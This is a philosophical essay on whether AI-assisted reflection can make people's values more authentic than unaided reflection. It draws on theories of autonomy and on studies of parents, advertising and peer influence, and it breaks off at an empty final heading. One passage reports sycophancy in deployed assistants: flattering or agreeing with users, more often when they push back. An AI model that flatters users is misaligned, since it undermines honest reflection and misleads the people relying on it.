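# Can AI-Assisted Reflection Give People More Authentic Values Than They Reach Unaided?

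## The claim and the argument for it

AI-assisted reflection means examining one's values in conversation with an AI system that asks questions, summarises the answers or challenges them. Some philosophers and AI researchers think it could help people reach values that are more truly their own than those they absorb from family, culture, advertising and peers. Critics answer that the AI is also an outside influence, possibly a stronger one than any advertisement.

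In an invented case, a law graduate says she values a prestigious career. Her parents are lawyers, her classmates are competing for places at the same few firms, and recruiters from those firms have been taking her to dinner since her second year. Shortly before starting as a trainee, she asks an AI whether the ambition is really hers. The AI asks whether she would still want the job if nobody she knew could ever find out which firm employed her. It follows her answer with more questions and gives no verdict. An hour later she may have dropped the ambition, kept it for reasons she can now state, or realised that she likes arguing cases and could do that almost anywhere. People who favour this kind of conversation hold that whichever value she ends up with is more her own than the one she would otherwise have had when she started the job.

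### What the terms mean

A value here is something a person treats as important across many situations and uses to settle conflicts between wants. Liking one job offer better than another is only a preference, but caring about prestige is a value if it also affects where the graduate lives, whom she befriends and what she gives up when work conflicts with a holiday. Psychologists often measure values by describing a person in a sentence and asking respondents how much they resemble that person. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of whether language models can work out people's values from casual chat, used a questionnaire of this kind, based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. One item reads "It is important to her to form her views independently." Another describes a woman who wants to own costly things to show her wealth. The graduate might recognise herself in both and then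 have to decide which matters more to her.

A value is authentic if it is the person's own by some stated test. Philosophers disagree about the test, but on any plausible version an authentic value need not be morally correct. The graduate might examine herself honestly and conclude that she wants money and status and does not much mind who loses out. Or she might volunteer at a legal aid clinic because all her friends do, in which case the value would be admirable but not authentic. *Design Sketches* (2026), a set of proposals by the research organisation Forethought for AI tools that help people make decisions, concedes that people "can make endorsed decisions that are bad for the world". Forethought still leans towards the view that the world goes better when people decide well by their own standards, but the claim about authenticity does not depend on that view.

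"Unaided" here means only "without AI". The unaided graduate still has her parents, her friends, a tutor, novels, and the recruiters. The comparison is therefore between talking to an AI and whatever she would have done instead, which might be a long evening with an aunt who left the profession or no reflection at all. The result depends a good deal on that alternative, which researchers seldom know. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of conversations with the company's own AI model, found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned having turned to other sources, such as family, friends, professionals or websites. Transcripts could not show whom people would have asked without Claude.

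The AI in such a conversation is almost always a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Its developer trains it to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, then trains it further to hold a conversation. The model has no information about the graduate beyond what she types, what the product has stored from earlier chats, and any files or accounts she has given it access to, so it usually has only her side of the story. Its questions depend on the text it learned from and the training its developer gave it, so other people's decisions influence them even when nobody picked a particular question.

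### From drugs to software

People hoped that technology might improve human values before chatbots existed. Philosophers call such improvement moral enhancement, and at first they mostly meant drugs and devices. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) lists several: oxytocin and serotonin, two chemicals that affect mood and social behaviour; transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends magnetic pulses through the skull; and neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a reading of it. The aim was to make people more trusting and more willing to cooperate. Some philosophers thought voluntary use permissible or even desirable, and others wanted to make enhancement compulsory. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that human moral instincts evolved for a very different society and are inadequate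 for the dangers of this one.

Critics worried about side effects, autonomy, personal identity, and free riders who would skip the treatment and exploit everyone who had taken it. Lara and Deckers add that trusting people more is no improvement if those people are untrustworthy. They also argue that morality requires understanding a situation, deliberating about it and having reasons to act, none of which a hormone provides.

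Software seemed to offer a way round the problem. In the most extreme proposal, which Lara and Deckers call exhaustive enhancement, a machine makes the moral decisions and people carry them out, either because an implant steers them or because the system penalises them for deviating. Lara and Deckers reject this because nobody agrees which ethical theory to build in, designers make mistakes, and a society that obeyed such a machine would be stuck with the moral views it held when it switched the machine on. They point out that a nineteenth-century version would have preserved nineteenth-century views about slavery and women. A milder design is the moral advisor, an AI that tells the user what to do based on values that the user has chosen or the system has inferred. They favour the Socratic assistant, which tests the user's reasoning with questions and leaves the conclusion to the user.

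Most of this literature is about improving people's conduct, not making their values more authentic. A pill that made the graduate generous might improve her behaviour and still leave her with a value that came from a drug. The exhaustive machine doesn't use her values at all. A moral advisor takes them as given, so it would help her pursue prestige efficiently without helping her examine her desire for it. Only the Socratic assistant is an obvious candidate for helping her reach more authentic values.

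### The argument

The case for the claim needs five premises.

1. A value can be more or less a person's own, and the right kind of reflection makes it more so.
2. The values people form unaided owe much to influences they have never examined.
3. An AI can prompt that kind of reflection.
4. A value that a person revises in answer to an AI's questions is still that person's own.
5. The gain outweighs any new influence, loss of skill, dependence or narrowing that the AI brings with it.

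If all five hold, AI-assisted reflection can leave people with more authentic values than they would reach unaided.

Some people would reject the opening premise. The graduate loves her brother and has never examined why, yet it would be odd to say that this love is less her own than a career plan she has thought through carefully. Perhaps some values are fully a person's own without any reflection, and perhaps some kinds of reflection, such as anxious rumination, take people further from what they care about. This is why the premise specifies "the right kind" of reflection. The argument depends heavily on that phrase, so a defender has to explain what it means.

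The premise about unaided values is that people leave much of their surroundings' influence on their values unexamined. This is a stronger claim than that surroundings shape values, which is close to a truism. The graduate knows that her parents are lawyers, but she has never asked how much of her ambition would remain if they had a different profession.

An AI can easily prompt the graduate to ask herself this question, but a printed list of questions might do as much. The more interesting claim is that an AI does it better than the list, or reaches people whom nobody else would question. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions in which people describe taking personal troubles, including moral and existential ones, to general-purpose chatbots. They liked that the chatbot is always available, does not judge, lets them stay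 anonymous and creates no obligation in return. Reddit posters may not resemble other users, but those features would understandably appeal to the graduate, since nearly everyone she could ask has a stake in her answer.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI systems can disempower the people who use them, distinguishes changes of mind that belong to the user from those that do not. Its labelling rules do not flag a conversation in which the AI helps someone put into words a value they already held but had not fully examined. Nor do they flag what they call genuine moral learning, in which a person changes their position after thinking the new view over and feels that it represents their values. The first rule is hard to dispute, but the second relies on a feeling that a persuasive enough system might produce along with the view.

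The argument can also be turned against AI-assisted reflection. A defender casts doubt on unaided values by stressing how much people's surroundings shape them without their noticing, but the AI is part of those surroundings too. If the recruiters' dinners count against the graduate's ambition because she never examined their effect on her, the AI's choice of questions should count against her revised value unless she examines that effect too. The defender therefore needs to show how the questions differ from the dinners. A natural candidate is that a question openly gives her something to reason about, while a dinner can influence her without any reasoning. The philosopher Philipp Koralus has a more developed answer, based on whether a judgement would survive further questions.

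Even if a revised value is hers, reflecting with AI may do more harm than good. Her moral judgment might weaken from lack of practice, which philosophers call moral deskilling. Or she might keep the ability but stop using it, and bring every hard choice to the assistant. And if millions of graduates consult the same few systems, they may all reflect on the same narrow set of questions. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) surveyed 1,505 American adults, 1,163 of whom used language models. Among the users, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers. Yet 42% said AI had improved their critical thinking, while 8% said it had made it worse. These self-reports don't settle whether the benefits outweigh the harms, because someone who has lost a skill may not notice.

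### Three strengths of the conclusion

"AI-assisted reflection can give people more authentic values" could mean that some AI could, in principle, do this for some person. That is hard to deny for anyone who accepts that a friend's well-aimed question can make a value more one's own, unless a machine's question is different in kind. Koralus's argument matters most here.

A bolder version of the claim is that a well-designed assistant would probably make most users' values more authentic. Lara and Deckers defend something close to this, although their goal is moral improvement. They offer guidelines for future software and argue that it would work faster than traditional methods such as religion and education, with fewer risks than drugs. Forethought's sketch of an AI coach is closer to the graduate's problem. The coach would leave most of the talking to the user, ask probing questions, push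 back where something seems wrong, and help the user separate "what I want" from "what I think I should want". Forethought describes the sketch as a rough note, has limited confidence in it, and admits that some of the people with the most to gain may be the least likely to try such a tool.

The boldest version is that the assistants people already use have this effect now. Outright defenders of this version are harder to find. Forethought says only that standard chatbots can already help with some of what it describes. Evidence for one version may not support another. For example, a successful trial of a careful Socratic tool would show little about how an ordinary chatbot affects the graduate.

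Many people already do roughly that. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice. In Rainie and Anderson's survey of American users, 34% said a language model had played a role in a career change. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked a narrower question and found that one in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support. Anthropic counted conversations instead of people and classified about 6% of its sample as personal guidance, of which 26% concerned work and careers. None of these studies measured how many people ask whether a value is their own. Anthropic's category covered people asking what they should do, and most of the graduate's peers presumably ask whether to take the job.

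People tend to like the ethical advice AI gives them. In 2023 Christian Terwiesch and two colleagues at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania compared ChatGPT's ethical advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the ethics column in *The New York Times*. According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, participants who did not know the source preferred the AI's advice 59.6% of the time. This is about the best evidence there is for assistants as deployed, and it concerns their role as moral advisors. Appiah's explanation was that the AI is persuasive and has found a "cultural average". If Appiah is right, the result is a problem for the claim about authenticity, because a graduate who wants to know whether her ambition came from the culture around her gains little from advice that reflects the average of that culture.

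Deployed assistants also show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them, which would undermine Socratic questioning. Anthropic's automated grader found it in 9% of guidance conversations overall and in 18% of those where users pushed back against what Claude had told them. The graduate is quite likely to push back because she has invested years in her ambition, and that is when she most needs the next question. Sycophancy varies between models. On relationship advice, where sycophantic conversations were most numerous, Anthropic measured half the rate in Claude Opus 4.7 that it had measured in Opus 4.6, so any judgment of assistants "as now deployed" needs to specify the model and date.

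## What makes a value a person's own

Whether the argument's opening premise is true depends on what makes a value someone's own. The graduate's ambition may be hers if she endorses having it, or if she would not disown it after learning how she acquired it. It may have to fit with the rest of what she values, or it may be hers if a better-informed version of her would want her to have it. Philosophers developed these ideas mostly to explain free will, autonomy or what is good for a person, so each needs some adapting to serve as a test of authenticity.

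### Endorsing one's own desires

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as take a job, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some first-order desire. Frankfurt cared most about second-order volitions, the second-order desires in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug in order to understand the patients, but not want the craving to lead to taking it, and so have a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

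Frankfurt's main example is a pair of addicts who both want the drug and want to abstain. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. By siding with that desire he makes it "more truly his own", and if the craving moves him to take the drug anyway, he can sensibly describe it as a force other than his own. The other addict doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt calls such a person a wanton. A wanton may still reason very well about how to get what he wants.

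The graduate's ambition passes this test if she wants it to be what moves her. If she is embarrassed by it and wishes she didn't care what her classmates think, but accepts the offer anyway, she resembles the unwilling addict. If she has never considered the matter, she is a wanton about her career, even if she prepared carefully for the interviews. A good question could then go beyond uncovering a value and prompt her to decide, for the first time, whether she wants this ambition to move her.

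The standard objection is that a second-order volition is only another desire. The philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 why it should have any special authority over the desire it is about. If it gets its authority from a third-order desire, that desire needs a fourth, and so on without end. Frankfurt had anticipated this problem, arguing that when a person commits decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question about what she wants to want. He later described wholeheartedness as being satisfied with one's will and having no active interest in changing it. This explains how the regress stops, but it is less clear why stopping there makes the desire her own, since people also stop asking because they are stubborn or tired.

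Endorsement also has causes. Frankfurt did not restrict the grounds for a second-order volition, and he allowed that people may form one on a whim. Suppose the recruiters' dinners led the graduate both to want the job and to be proud of wanting it. She now endorses her ambition without reservation, so on Frankfurt's account it is hers.

### Learning where a value came from

The philosopher John Christman holds that whether a desire is a person's own depends partly on how she came to have it. The original version of his account, which Alfred Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, has three conditions. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance did not depend on anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection was at least minimally rational and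 involved no self-deception.

Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* (2005) moved the test from the process to its result. In this version, the test is whether a person would feel deeply alienated from a trait if she reflected on it in light of how she came by it. Alienation is stronger than mild regret, in that she would feel constrained by the trait as though by an outside force, want to repudiate it and try to resist its effects. Christman's example is a revolutionary who is devoted to the cause only because captors once kidnapped and tortured her, an episode she has suppressed. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt. But a person may think her upbringing was too strict and still accept how she turned out.

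The two versions can give different answers about the graduate. If she had noticed during her second year how the dinners were changing her, she might have stopped going, and her ambition would then fail the original test. Looking back now, she may dislike the recruiters' methods but still be glad they got her interested in commercial law, in which case her ambition passes the later test. Almost everyone values something because of an influence they would have resented at the time, so the later version seems closer to what people mean by a value being their own.

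A manipulator who shaped a person's value might also have shaped the way she reflects on it. Christman replies that reflection does not count if distorting factors guarantee its outcome. His examples are drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation that stops a person considering alternatives, and schooling that severely limits the chance to raise questions. This reply works well enough for the kidnapped revolutionary. But parents who beam whenever their daughter mentions the firm can influence her reflection without guaranteeing its outcome, so the condition does not rule out their influence. Christman concedes that the condition needs refining, because everyone's self-reflection is distorted to some extent.

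Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) add in *Autonomy by Design* that a person must also be able, at least in principle, to become aware that a value has shifted, since otherwise she cannot judge whether the shift fits her deepest commitments. If the graduate's taste for rank grew so gradually that she thinks she always had it, she would have no reason to ask about the dinners.

Christman's test is hypothetical, so if the graduate's ambition would survive the full story of its origins, it was already hers before she opened the chat, and an hour of questions could only confirm this. On his view, reflection makes her values more her own mainly by leading her to drop those that fail the test, which increases the share that are authentic. A review of his book *The Politics of Persons* objects that merely hypothetical reflection is too weak a requirement for autonomy.

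### Fitting with everything else she values

On a coherence account, a value is a person's own to the extent that it fits with her other values and beliefs and they support one another. The usual way to reach this coherence is to adjust general principles and judgments about particular cases until the two agree. John Rawls, who used this method to work out a theory of justice, called the resulting state reflective equilibrium. Laura Ekstrom later defended a coherence theory of autonomy, in which the preferences that cohere with the rest of a person's character are most truly her own.

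The graduate recognised herself in two items from the questionnaire used in *AI and My Values*, one about forming her own views and another about owning costly things to show her wealth. These conflict, since she can hardly pride herself on independence while ranking firms by what her classmates think of them. She could resolve this by giving up prestige, or by deciding that a few years at a famous firm would pay off her debts and let her be independent later. Since both solutions are coherent, coherence alone is no reason to prefer either.

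Indoctrinated people are a harder problem. Someone who grew up in a closed sect may have values that fit together far better than most people's, because they never encountered anything that conflicted with them. Defenders reply that the equilibrium has to be wide, which means it must take in facts about other ways of life, criticisms of one's own and an account of how people come to believe what they do, and that most indoctrination would not survive this. But some would. If the sect has taught its members that doubt is a symptom of corruption, they will take every criticism they hear as confirmation of the doctrine. A defender can either accept that such values are authentic or in effect borrow Christman's test and rule them out because of how the members acquired them.

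The graduate's case is milder and more common. Her parents, friends and tutors all think a prestigious career is sensible to want, so her own wish for one has little to conflict with.

### What a better-informed self would want

Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. In his example, a traveller who feels ill craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed version of him would want him to want clear fluids. Michael Smith later gave a similar account of reasons for action, in which the idealised self acts as an adviser and must also have a coherent set of desires. Neither was defining authenticity, but their accounts are easy to adapt. On the adapted version, the graduate's ambition is authentic if an adviser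 with her psychology and all the relevant facts would want her to have it. The adviser would know how late junior lawyers work and how long she would enjoy telling people the name of her employer.

Idealisation handles simple mistakes well. If she wants to join the firm for its human rights work and it does none, the adviser would tell her so. In other cases, the result depends on how the idealising is done. David Sobel pointed out that knowing the facts about a life is different from knowing what it is like to live it, and that one adviser may be unable to hold several lives in mind at once. If the adviser samples them in turn, the order may matter. An adviser who first imagines twenty years as a partner might then be unable to enjoy working at a legal aid clinic, while one who starts with twenty years at the clinic might find the partnership unbearable. Connie Rosati added that absorbing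 so much information would change a person's character, and the graduate could reasonably ask why someone with her memories but a different character should have any authority over her.

It is hard to say what would make a procedure for reflecting on a person's values correct. A procedure for telling the time is good if it gives the right time, but there is no independent fact about her values for this procedure to get right, because its output was supposed to determine what they are. If she chooses the procedure, her present confusions affect the choice. If her idealised self chooses it, the account is circular, because the procedure is needed to determine what that self would choose.

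Smith expected fully rational people to converge. A more cautious reply is to count only the results on which all reasonable procedures agree and to accept that the rest is indeterminate. The account then still works for factual errors and probably for much self-deception, but it may not settle whether the graduate should care about prestige. Koralus's erotetic equilibrium, a judgement that would survive an appropriate range of further questions, raises a similar problem about which range is appropriate.

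### Finding values and making them

So far the graduate has been looking for something already there. Suppose instead that she compares the firm with the legal aid clinic and finds that neither is better for her. They are not equally good either. If they were, adding a few hundred pounds to the firm's salary would make it the better option, but a raise that size would leave her just as torn. The philosopher Ruth Chang says that such options are on a par. They are comparable and similar in value, but they differ so much in kind that none of "better", "worse" and "equal" applies.

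Chang describes two ways of choosing between options on a par. A person can drift, taking one without putting her will behind anything about it. Or she can commit, by putting her will behind some feature of an option, which gives her a new reason to choose it. If the graduate commits to the clinic because she wants to be someone people can call when they are about to lose their homes, she has partly made the value she acts on.

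Daniel Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, uses this idea to work out what an AI could contribute. He assumes an AI that has no biases and draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist. If a person's values already rank her options, the AI can help her see the ranking by finding facts or by asking questions that clarify how much she values an outcome. It can't do this when the options are on a par, because there is no ranking to find. He concludes more generally that if a person's values do not determine the rational choice without AI, adding AI does not change that.

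An AI can still help someone commit. Villiger imagines a person choosing between medicine and philosophy. A conversation might lead her to think that she wants to become someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being. Or she might find the idea of pursuing truth, whether or not it is useful, in the AI's text and adopt it as her reason. He considers the objection that the AI is then the author of her choice. He answers that she would have no reason for her choice if she followed ChatGPT's recommendation merely because ChatGPT made it, but that if she recognises something in the text as a reason and adopts it, the reason becomes hers. This is a form of endorsement, so it raises the question Frankfurt left open of whether it matters what caused the endorsement.

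Villiger is also doubtful about choices that change the chooser. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people things they could not have known beforehand and may alter what they value. The first years of legal practice might be a mild example. Some bioethicists have proposed software that would read a patient's emails and posts to predict which treatment the patient would want, and a similar system could be imagined for careers. Villiger thinks such a system would face a dilemma. If it generalised from similar people who had taken the job, it would rely on their values, not the graduate's. If it generalised from her own record, it would have her values but no information about how she values a life she has never lived.

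In practice, it is hard to tell whether someone is torn because her options are on a par or because she doesn't know something that would settle the choice, since both feel much the same. Her behaviour doesn't distinguish the two cases well either. Villiger notes that someone who commits to tennis over football will keep choosing tennis, as if she had always preferred it. An AI that infers values from past choices could therefore tell the graduate that she "really" prefers corporate law when the question is still open and hers to settle.

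Reflection can also change the value it examines. Christman describes a woman who tells her partner at breakfast that she has been reflecting on how much their long relationship is worth to her. Her partner may be shaken even if she has concluded that she is more committed than ever. A person can be unsettled in the same way when she starts to question a commitment of her own that she had never doubted. The graduate's love for her brother might be slightly weaker after an hour of questioning, even if she discovered nothing about it.

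Reflection can help the graduate discover factual mistakes, conflicts between her values, and influences that would make her disown a value. Where her values do not settle the matter, it can also help her commit for a reason she adopts, and the resulting value is new. The premise that people can "find" their values therefore holds only if it allows for forming new ones and does not assume that everyone already has a full set of true values. An assistant built on that assumption would mislead some of its users.

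### Why feeling authentic is weak evidence

After an hour of questions, the graduate may feel that she has reached her real self. *Who's in Charge?* relied on such a feeling to recognise genuine moral learning. Psychologists have studied how people make these judgments, and their findings cast doubt on using the judgments as a measure of authenticity.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked people to imagine someone who had changed, for better or worse, and to judge whether the change came from that person's true self. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of these studies with 803 Americans, compared with 130 and 201 participants in the originals. Participants read short descriptions of people unlike themselves whose behavior had changed. They chose whether each change reflected the person's true self (the deepest and most essential part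 of them), a "surface self" made up of things learned from society or others, or neither.

Participants attributed more good changes than bad ones to the true self, an average of 2.72 out of four compared with 2.14 out of four. The gap was widest in a story about terrorism, where about 77% attributed a change for the better to the true self and 46% did so for a change for the worse. Whether the change was good or bad made no reliable difference in a story about a romantic partner. In a story about a boss, more participants attributed the bad change to the true self (59%) than the good one (44%). The overall effect was clear but smaller than in the original study.

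The other study is more troubling, because it shows that "good" meant good by the participant's own standards. Participants rated, on a nine-point scale, how much a change in a person came from the true self. Some changes were in a liberal direction, such as from sexist to egalitarian, and others were in a conservative one, such as from atheist to religious. Lee and Feldman found that liberals gave the liberal changes an average of 6.11 and the conservative changes 4.89, while conservatives gave the conservative changes 6.63 and the liberal ones 5.57. This effect was much larger than in 2014. Participants were also slightly more likely to see the true self in a change they thought fit social norms, although the correlations were mostly weak. Someone hoping to escape the influence of her culture would want nearly the opposite from a measure of authenticity.

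These participants were judging strangers, whereas the graduate would be judging herself. But Lee and Feldman cite earlier work in which people tended to see their own true selves as morally good too, so there is little reason to expect the graduate to be an exception. A contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* argued that vanity cannot fully explain people's belief in a good true self, since the same tendency appears when they judge others.

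Christman illustrates how this can go wrong with the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is married and in love with his cousin Sue. When Jude reflects on his feelings, he classes them as a relative's friendly concern, because that is what he thinks a decent married man should feel. His jealousy and cold sweats are better evidence of what he cares about. The graduate could make the same mistake if she thinks ambition is vulgar. She might give up the firm for the clinic, feel that her choice was authentic, and still be miserable within a year.

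If users of an AI assistant report that their values now feel more their own, this may be partly because they have moved towards values they approve of. The reports are still some evidence, particularly when a person says that a value is hers even though she is not proud of it. A study could check for this bias by comparing people who moved towards values they admire with people who moved away from them.

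### When one value is more authentic than another

The claim about AI is comparative, so it needs an account of authenticity that allows for degrees, or at least lets us compare a person's values with and without the AI. Frankfurt's decisive commitment is close to all-or-nothing, but a person can endorse more of her values or be less divided about them. Evidence would include whether the graduate still endorses her ambition months later and whether she acts on it. *An immediate danger from AI*, a professor's post about students who get AI to do their coursework, suggests another sign. Students' values can't be observed directly, but those who do value learning might agree to rules that remove the temptation to cheat. Similarly, if the graduate regards her concern with status as a weakness, she might welcome a friend who stopped her from checking the rankings.

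Coherence already comes in degrees. A researcher could count the conflicts among someone's stated values before and after a conversation, or test how well those values predict her choices. But an AI would also improve the score by helping the graduate rationalise her ambition, or by talking her out of every inconvenient value.

On the better-informed-self account, one set of values is more authentic than another if it is closer to what the idealised self would want. This gives a ranking only where different ways of idealising agree. Nobody can consult the idealised self, but researchers could give people accurate information, such as frank conversations with lawyers five years into the job, and see whether those who had reflected with the AI kept their values more often than those who had reflected without it. If the graduate's options are on a par, neither career is the more authentic answer.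 She can still choose more authentically by committing to a career than by drifting into it, and the evidence would be whether she can give a reason she stands by, not which career she chose.

Each value either passes or fails Christman's test, unless researchers measure how alienated the person feels from it, but they can still compare how many values pass. The test also suggests the most direct experiment, in which researchers would tell participants what had influenced them, including how the developer had instructed the AI and which questions the AI had chosen to ask, and then see which of their values they disowned. A control group who had reflected without AI would need an equally frank account of their own influences, which would be much harder to supply because no one has a full record of their upbringing.

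## How values form without AI

No one has a full record of their own upbringing, but researchers can estimate how much parents, advertising and peers shape people's values in general. The case for AI-assisted reflection depends on these influences being large and mostly unexamined. An AI has less to add if people already examine them well with the help of friends and teachers.

### Parents and culture

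Children's values somewhat resemble their parents', but upbringing may not be the reason, since parents also pass on genes. In PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children*, the political scientist Pete Hatemi complains that researchers have treated this correlation as evidence of transmission.

Twin studies can separate genes from upbringing. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins have more similar values than fraternal twins do, genes are the likely reason. Including the parents lets researchers estimate how much parents pass on their values in other ways. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016) applied this design in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, studying 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to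 11, with 388 mothers and 249 fathers. Everyone answered a questionnaire like the one in *AI and My Values*.

On average across eight values, and after correction for measurement error, genetic differences accounted for 37% of the variation between children. Their parents' values, passed on by means other than genes, accounted for about 1%. Other surroundings that the twins shared, possibly including friends, accounted for 10%, and experiences that only one twin had accounted for half. One of the eight values, called power by psychologists, includes status and prestige, so it is close to the graduate's ambition. Correlations between children's and parents' scores for power ranged from 0.13 to 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Parents' non-genetic influence explained 4% of the variation in children's power scores.

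If those figures held for adults, the graduate's parents would have done much less to make her ambitious than she might suppose. The figures may not, because the twins were at an age when children are only beginning to put their values into words. The estimate of parents' influence also includes only values that parents hold themselves and pass on. If a father cares little about status but pushes one daughter towards it and not her sister, his influence is counted in the half that siblings do not share. Kandler and colleagues warn against concluding that parents have a negligible influence.

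Adoptive families offer another test, because the parents and children share a home but not genes. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes in Adoptive and Biological Families* compared 394 families whose children were over 30, and found both genetic and non-genetic transmission for most of seven political attitudes. Upbringing mattered most for political orientation and egalitarianism, and genes for religiousness and social liberalism. Parents can therefore have a lasting influence, at least on politics. For values more broadly, *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all published twin studies, found that shared family environment generally had weaker effects than genes.

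None of these percentages measures culture's whole influence, because they describe only differences between people. If every family in a country prized prestige equally, that would explain none of the differences between their children, even though all the children had learned to want prestige. The graduate's wish to join a top-ranked firm also depends on a culture that ranks firms. *Parent-Child Value Similarity Across and Within Cultures* notes that a shared culture makes even unrelated people alike, so some of the similarity between parents and children does not come from the family.

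The genetic share also complicates the premise. The graduate has never examined how her genes influence her values, but few people would call a value foreign to her because it suits her temperament. Defenders of AI-assisted reflection presumably have outside influences in mind, and the twin studies suggest that these leave much about people's values unexplained.

### Advertising and the wants it creates

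Advertising looks like a clearer case of outside influence, since somebody pays for it to change what people want. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his 1958 book *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. Helping him find the goods would make sense, but if he had cultivated the demons himself, he might ask whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith thought modern economies were in this position because the firms that satisfy wants also create them through advertising and salesmanship. Michael Lipton, in *The Mythology of Affluence*, quotes the premise this argument depends on: if a person's wants are urgent, "they must be original with himself."

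The economist Friedrich Hayek attacked that premise in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He argued that, apart from food, shelter and sex, people learn to want almost everything by seeing others enjoy it. Nobody would want to read novels, for example, if nobody wrote any. If a want had to be original to matter, literature and most of the rest of culture would not matter. He accepted that producers influence tastes, but denied that any one producer determines what people want, because each competes with the others and with everything else in the consumer's surroundings.

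Hayek's reply defended the importance of learned wants, but it also applies to their authenticity. The graduate's love of arguing cases can be her own even if it came from a television drama. The premise about unaided values is compatible with this, because it concerns influences that people have never examined and doesn't require wants to be original. Galbraith's argument still has some force when the person who creates a want profits from it. The recruiters who take the graduate to dinner have a reason to show her the partners' offices but not the trainees' working hours, whereas a novelist who makes her love novels gains little from misleading her about them.

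There is little direct evidence that advertising changes values. Marketing researchers mostly measure sales. A 2011 meta-analysis by Raj Sethuraman and two colleagues found that a 1% increase in a brand's advertising raised its sales by about 0.12% in the short term. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) corrected for biases such as the tendency to publish striking results, and estimated a smaller effect than earlier work had. But sales of one brand are a poor guide to values. An advertisement may persuade someone to switch watches without making her care about watches. Thousands of advertisements might also together lead people to think that possessions matter, even if each one sells very little. A study of a single brand would miss that effect.

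Research on materialism comes closer. *The relationship between materialism and personal well-being* (2014) combined 259 independent samples and found that more materialistic people had somewhat lower well-being, with a correlation of −0.19 on the most widely used measures. The correlation does not show where the materialism came from or whether it lowered well-being, since unhappy people may turn to possessions for comfort. *When ads get into our psyche*, from CUSP, a British research centre on sustainable prosperity, treats consumer advertising as a cue that triggers materialistic thinking, with harmful results. But reacting to a cue is different from holding a value, and how much a lifetime of advertising changes people's values remains largely unknown.

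### Peers

Psychologists have studied peer pressure more directly, usually by asking people for their opinions after they hear a group agree on a different one. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* concludes that when little is at stake, as in judging lines or music, the resulting changes are often superficial and short-lived. People conform on moral questions too. Kundu and Cummins asked participants to judge moral dilemmas either alone or among actors who had agreed on their answers in advance, and the participants' views of what was permissible moved towards the group's. In another experiment, participants agreed with inappropriate penalties in a case of sexual harassment 46% of the time.

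But moral norms seem to resist social pressure better than other norms do. *Moral conformity in a digital world* describes a study in which people conformed mainly on social norms and norms of decency, and least on moral ones. The graduate may be more susceptible to pressure than this suggests, because whether to admire a famous firm is closer to a social question than a moral one.

Few experiments test whether the change lasts. In *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, 37 children rated faces, saw other children's supposed ratings and rated the faces again a day later. Faces that the other children had supposedly liked more still scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than faces everyone had agreed on. There was no such effect for faces the others had supposedly liked less. We can infer little about adult values from this. We also can't infer from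 an hour with strangers what three years among ambitious classmates does to someone, since the graduate chose some of these people as friends and wants their respect.

### Wanting what is within reach

Circumstances can also change what people want without anybody trying to influence them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called such wants adaptive preferences. They adjust, without the person noticing, to what she can get. A law student who says she never wanted to work in corporate law may sincerely believe it, but she may have started believing it only after the last firm rejected her.

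Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, which he thought a free person could do. He also distinguished it from learning. Someone who moves to a city and comes to love it will often still love it when she could move back, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse once the other option becomes available. If a firm made the classmate a late offer and her contempt for corporate law immediately disappeared, that would suggest the contempt was adaptive. Elster also noticed the opposite tendency, to want things because they are out of reach. The firm may appeal to the graduate partly because it turns nearly everyone down.

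Adaptive preference formation is a better example of an unexamined influence than most advertising, because it works only if the person doesn't notice it. However, Elster's analysis does not establish how common adaptive preferences are. A blunt friend could also ask the classmate about the timing.

### Defending the opposite view

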